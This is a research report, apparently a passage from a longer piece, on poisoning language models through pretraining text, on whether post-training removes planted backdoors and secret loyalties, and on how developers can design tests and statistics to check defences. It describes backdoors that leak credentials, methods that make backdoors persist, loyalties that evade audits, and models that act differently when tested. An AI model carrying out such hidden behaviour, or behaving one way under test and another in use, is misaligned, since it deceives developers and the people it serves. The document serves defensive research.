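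This account is an inference from experiments that differ in many other ways. If it is right, reinforcement learning should be especially poor at removing hidden behaviour, because it can only discourage what the model does during training. Hu's agents almost never ran the command without the trigger, so reinforcement learning would have had little to discourage.

It would also be bad news for a developer worried about a planted loyalty. Suppose the assistant practises judging thousands of bids to run ports, none of them from the favoured company. It would judge them all fairly, and the training would not change how it judges that company's bids. The practice would need to include the favoured company, or at least a wide enough variety of companies that the model learns to ignore who the bidder is.

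Clean training can also weaken a hidden behaviour without targeting it. In one of Souly's experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Further training on about 100,000 harmless examples, none of which included a harmful request, then brought the attack success rate close to zero. Souly also found that extra clean data makes little difference when it is mixed with the poison, so the order seems to matter. Poison in the pretraining data always comes before post-training, which favours the developer.

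*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakening in agents that fix software. It assumes a stronger attacker, who gives the developer a model that already contains a backdoor. After a trigger, the backdoor made the agent send secret credentials to the attacker. With one attempt per prompt, clean supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of work cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in a 30-billion-parameter model.

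Reinforcement learning then barely changed the remaining rates, leaving them at 20% and 8%. When the researchers put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the larger model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. They don't know why. The test used 100 prompts, so the rise is six more failures.

Supervised fine-tuning therefore weakened Zhan's backdoor but brought out the one planted by Hu and colleagues. The difference may be that Zhan's attacker trained the backdoor into models that could already follow instructions, so they had no format left to learn. Zhan's attacker also taught the behaviour by example, which may matter too. Zhan and colleagues note that both studies suggest the way an attacker teaches a backdoor affects how well it lasts.

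They also found that backdoors survived better when they were stronger to begin with, and when the changes that clean training made to the model worked less against them. The second finding is consistent with the idea that clean examples mainly remove what they directly counter. An attacker who used these findings to prepare the 7-billion-parameter model before release raised the final success rate from 20% to 76%. An outsider who can only put text on the web has no such control over the model, so this result is weak evidence about descriptive poisons.

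### Gone, or only quiet?

Post-training may suppress a planted behaviour without removing its cause, even when the behaviour no longer appears in tests. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues studied this with attackers who can reach several stages of post-training. They poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data of four models so that a trigger phrase made the models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples was enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then brought the success rate close to zero, so a developer who tested the finished model would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

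The result changed when an attacker also poisoned the preference data. In one method of preference training, the developer trains a reward model to imitate people's preferences, then uses it to score the assistant's answers. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself, but in the larger models it brought out the backdoor if the attacker had also poisoned the earlier training stage. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates such backdoors without eliminating them.

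Another of their experiments weakens this conclusion. When they put a stage of clean preference training between the two poisoned stages, the later poison could no longer revive the backdoor. The earlier planted behaviour may have been exploitable only because no clean stage had come in between. This is encouraging for developers who control their preference data, but nobody has run the same test with poison in the pretraining data.

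Some safety researchers conjecture that planted descriptions could make later poisoning easier. They reason that if a model has already learned in detail whom to serve and how a loyal agent acts, training it to become one might take fewer and less suspicious examples.

Further training on harmless data might also undo some of what post-training achieved. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that when developers train a finished assistant further, it tends to drift back towards its pretrained behaviour, which they call elasticity. In their experiments, performance on the post-training goals fell quickly at first, then much more slowly as the model approached its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

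Their explanation treats a language model as a compressor of its training data. A model with limited capacity can't fit everything perfectly, so it gives priority to the larger dataset. When a small amount of new training disturbs the model, the theory predicts that

loss of fit to a dataset ∝ 1 ÷ size of the dataset

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the post-training data, further training should damage what the model learned in post-training about 10,000 times faster than what it learned in pretraining. The theory makes strong simplifying assumptions, including that the datasets are independent and their contents follow a particular statistical distribution, so the exact ratio shouldn't be taken literally.

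The same work also reports a surprising effect called rebound, in which more thoroughly aligned models reverted faster when fine-tuned in the opposite direction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that some examples cause far more of this drift than others, and that the worst are those whose target answers differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted.

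The theory doesn't clearly support the idea that a planted behaviour will come back whenever someone fine-tunes the assistant. The size of the pretraining data protects pretrained behaviour, and the planted documents are a tiny part of that data. If they count as a small dataset of their own, further training should disturb what they taught even faster than it disturbs what post-training taught. The planted behaviour would be protected only if the rest of the corpus supported it too, which is more likely for a general stereotype about AI than for loyalty to one company. Tice and colleagues also saw little drift in either direction when they fine-tuned their finished models on harmless material.

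No published experiment seems to have tested whether ordinary fine-tuning can revive a targeted behaviour that came from planted descriptions. The closest evidence is the reward-hacking study, in which the documents' influence returned once later training rewarded the behaviour they described.

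## How can a developer test whether a defence has held?

To test a defence properly, a developer has to plant a harmless description in a research model, so that they know what to look for. Ordinary checks on a finished assistant reveal very little. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents matched clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the planted command without its trigger. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that auditors who could only question a model from outside missed narrow loyalties when they didn't know the beneficiary, and usually missed them even when they did.

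### Four models

To test a defence, a developer can adapt the earlier example and plant text claiming that the assistant favours an invented company's bids to run a port. Nobody can profit from this stand-in for a real poison, and nothing else in the corpus mentions the company. The developer trains a clean model, a poisoned one, a defended one, and one that is both poisoned and defended. Models that don't get the planted or curated documents should get the same amount of neutral text instead. All four then go through the same post-training.

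If each test presents ten equally good bids, an unbiased assistant will pick the invented company about 10% of the time. For example, the clean and defended models might both pick it at that rate, while the poisoned model picks it 50% of the time and the poisoned-and-defended model 20%.

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean | 40 points | Whether the planted text worked at all |
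| Defended and clean | 0 points | Whether the defence itself creates a bias |
| Poisoned-and-defended and poisoned | 30 points | How much the defence removed |
| Poisoned-and-defended and defended | 10 points | How much of the planted bias remains |

In this example, the defence leaves a quarter of the effect in place. If the poisoned model had also picked the company only 10% of the time, a low rate in the fourth model would not be evidence that the defence works.

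Skipping the fourth model would save compute, but its behaviour can't be reliably estimated from the other three because the effects of different training texts don't always add up. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. After fine-tuning on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, their model never showed the planted behaviour of answering in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples of a similar kind, it answered in German on 72% of prompts with the trigger and none without it. They suggest that the clean examples help the model learn what distinguishes the poisoned ones. It is unknown whether curated descriptions could strengthen the effect of a planted description in the same way, but a developer would need to train the fourth model to find out.

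### What to ask the models

Each test should come in two versions that differ only in the feature that matters. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind on models the researchers had trained to follow misleading hints. They asked 200 questions with and without a hint, and counted how often the hint changed a right answer to the wrong one it suggested. In the port test, the developer could swap the invented company's name with a rival's and leave the bids unchanged.

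Some bias exists without any poison, which is another reason to have a clean model. Even before it was trained to follow hints, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B followed the hint on 26% of the questions it could answer without one. The developer should also check accuracy, because a broken model can appear to pass. One method that He and colleagues tried on a smaller model cut how often it followed the hint from 72% to 0.6%, but the model then got only 0.7% of the hinted questions right.

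The test situations must not appear in the curated text, or a good score might only show that the model has memorised the right answers. Ideally, whoever writes the curated text wouldn't know which situation the planted text describes, since a real defender won't know either.

A developer who trains a model with source tags needs to test it without a tag, with a trusted tag, and with the tag that the planted documents carried. If the bias is common under the planted documents' tag and rare under the trusted one, the tag has confined the bias without removing it, so the developer must stop users from changing the tag. If the bias is rare under every tag, the model may have learned less from those documents. To confirm this, the developer would check that a model trained on the same text without tags shows the bias.

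Reasoning can also hide a change in a model's behaviour. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. The test measured how often the model declined resources or influence beyond what its task needed. When the model reasoned before answering, it declined only 1.2 percentage points less often than a model trained on only good advice, a difference that could be due to chance. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. A developer should therefore test both settings, especially if customers can turn reasoning off to save money.

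### When to test

The developer should repeat the tests after every training stage, since a planted behaviour may appear only once the model has learned to act as an assistant. In the largest models that Hu and colleagues trained with the file-path trigger, the attack success rate after pretraining ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across three runs, with 32 attempts per prompt. After post-training, it was between 87.9% and 96.7% in all three. A developer who tested only the base model with the 1.3% rate might have thought it was nearly safe.

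Tests should continue after release, because customers often fine-tune models further. He et al. tried two kinds of further training on models whose bad behaviour they had suppressed. One used 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, and the other used the data that had caused the behaviour. Behaviour suppressed by supervised fine-tuning often came back easily, although in one smaller model this method held up best when the further training used a large amount of the original data.

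In the port test, the developer could fine-tune two models on a few examples of the bias, one that was only defended and one that was both poisoned and defended. If the second model learns the bias from fewer examples, the defence has probably not removed all of the planted text's influence, even if the bias had disappeared from the model's answers.

### Testing the defences separately and together

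To compare source tags with added descriptions, the developer needs four models, one with neither defence, one with only source tags, one with only added descriptions, and one with both. Training each with and without the planted text takes eight pretraining runs. Post-training takes much less compute, so the developer can give one copy of each model ordinary post-training and another copy post-training with extra examples of fair treatment. Comparing the undefended models trained with and without the planted text, before and after ordinary post-training, shows what post-training achieves alone.

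Suppose tags alone leave 50% of the planted effect and descriptions alone leave 40%. If each defence removes the same proportion whether or not the other is present, the two together should leave 20%. If they leave 35%, the defences partly overlap or interfere with each other, and the second may not be worth adding.

### How many prompts are enough?

A rare behaviour can escape even a well-designed test. If it appears on a fraction p of triggered prompts, the chance of never seeing it in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs

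n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 1.4%, this gives about 213 prompts. That was the final rate when Hu and colleagues planted 2,500 documents and allowed 32 attempts per prompt, so the test would require about 6,800 answers. At their single-attempt rate of 0.07%, a developer would need about 4,300 prompts, with one answer each. Single attempts require fewer answers in total because the successes were concentrated on certain prompts, so trying a new prompt is usually more useful than repeating an old one.

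If the behaviour never appears in n independent prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that its rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n. For 1,000 prompts, that limit is about 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 biased answers in a million. The limit applies only to situations like those tested, so testing a thousand port bids without the trigger doesn't show how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

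Answers to repeated or reworded prompts are not fully independent. The audits in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* used ten prompts for each method and model, and collected three answers to each prompt. If all thirty answers were independent and none detected anything, the upper limit on the detection rate would be about 10%. If the three answers to each prompt always agreed, there would be only ten independent tests, and the limit would be 26%.

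A developer can learn more from each prompt by measuring how likely the behaviour is, even when it doesn't occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this likelihood, p, by taking many answers to a prompt or by calculating the probability the model gave to one particular answer. They then gave each prompt a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Among the highest-scoring prompts, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set. Suppose the highest likelihood is 0.1% among 100 prompts and 1% among 1,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts then multiplies the logarithm of this likelihood by two-thirds, so the forecast is about 4.6% for 10,000 prompts and 13% for 100,000.

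Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that test prompts resemble real ones, so a developer can't use it to forecast the effect of a trigger missing from the test prompts.

Measuring how much a defence helps means comparing two models, ideally on the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such paired comparisons, including ones that allow for groups of related questions. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable difference as 2.8 standard errors, which a test will detect 80% of the time. The number of independent situations needed is therefore

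n = (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

where d is the difference to detect and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' results. If the models disagree on 16% of situations, s is about 0.4, and detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 500 situations. Detecting half that difference takes about 2,000.

Kaplan also suggests checking the test itself. One way is to run it twice on the same model, since any difference must then be noise. In Kaplan's test of self-interest, which used 30 questions in six wordings each, this difference was typically about three points. A second check is to create effects of known size, which in the port test would mean planting different amounts of the same text. This shows the weakest bias the test can detect.

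### Cost and realism

One pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Running four versions of an experiment once each would take 80,000 hours, and eight would take 160,000. The same researchers also trained a finished base model on one billion extra tokens, about 1/550 as much text as the full run. If computing time depends only on the number of tokens, this extra stage would take around 36 hours, so a developer could repeat each version of the experiment many times.

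The low-compute version is useful for comparing different sets of curated documents, but it is less realistic because it puts all the planted text at the end of training, where text can have an outsized effect, and gives the model little time to learn which source tags indicate reliable text. A reasonable compromise is to pretrain smaller models from scratch. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter runs each used 16 H200 chips for four and a half days, or about 1,700 chip-hours. Training all four models three times would take about 21,000 chip-hours, similar to a single run by Tice and colleagues.

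Repeating training runs matters a lot. With the rare-string trigger, the final success rates in three runs of the same experiment ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. A developer who trained one undefended model that reached 20.0% and one defended model that reached 3.8% might conclude that the defence removed four-fifths of the effect, when the whole difference could be due to chance. Testing the same two models on more prompts would not reveal the mistake.

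The tests also need to resemble real use. Two-choice questions take little compute and small models can answer them, but an assistant that helps to award a port contract would read long documents, use tools and write a recommendation. A developer could use simple questions to choose between defences, then test the best ones on a stronger model doing realistic work. Realistic tasks would also make it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is a risk in any test of behaviour.

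### Adding an attacker who adapts

In tests so far, the planted text has stayed the same. Forethought proposes a contest between attackers and defenders, which would add an attacker who adapts. The attackers win if the model misbehaves in use and the defenders fail to detect the attack. A defence that leaves the text in would need a different rule, such as a maximum rate for the planted behaviour. Forethought already suggests a similar rule, which lets the defenders win without detecting anything if they can prevent harm once the model is in use.

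To represent an outsider, the attackers could start out able only to add web text. The organisers could then show them the source tags, then the curated documents, and finally let them practise against the whole defence. If the attackers succeed only after seeing the curated documents, the developer knows to keep those documents private. When the defenders can't recover, Forethought would give them advantages such as secrecy about their methods, records of where all the data came from, or the right to move last with more computing power.

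Some of the proposed experiments concern loyalties that only a secret password activates. The defenders could plant ten passwords of their own, train the model to ignore them, and see whether it also stops responding to the attackers' password. They could instead train in a "master password" that overrides the others, and include it in every prompt once the model is in use. Forethought describes the proposal as a rough research note and reports no results.

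The defenders might also find a method that works only against the attack they practised on, so the final round should use attacks they have never seen.

### What a harmless stand-in can't show

A simple stand-in may be much easier to plant than a real loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a fixed response to a fixed phrase reached a 100% activation rate after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the narrow loyalty needed about 60,000 to reach roughly 70%. A test with a fixed response could greatly underestimate how much text an attacker needs to plant a loyalty. Post-training may also affect the stand-in and the real loyalty differently, since safety examples discourage many harmful behaviours but have little to do with a preference for an invented port company.

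How the developer plants the behaviour also matters. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 56 models to have hidden behaviours, some on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. With its best tool, an automated auditor identified the behaviour in 83% to 87% of attempts on the models trained on documents, compared with 58% across all the models. This might mean descriptive poisons are easier to find, but the researchers fine-tuned a finished assistant on 40,000 documents about each behaviour, which could leave much clearer signs than a few hundred documents scattered through pretraining.

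The developer also knows which company the planted text favours, so every test can include that company. In a real attack they would have to guess the company, and a thousand tests with the wrong companies could all miss the poisoning.
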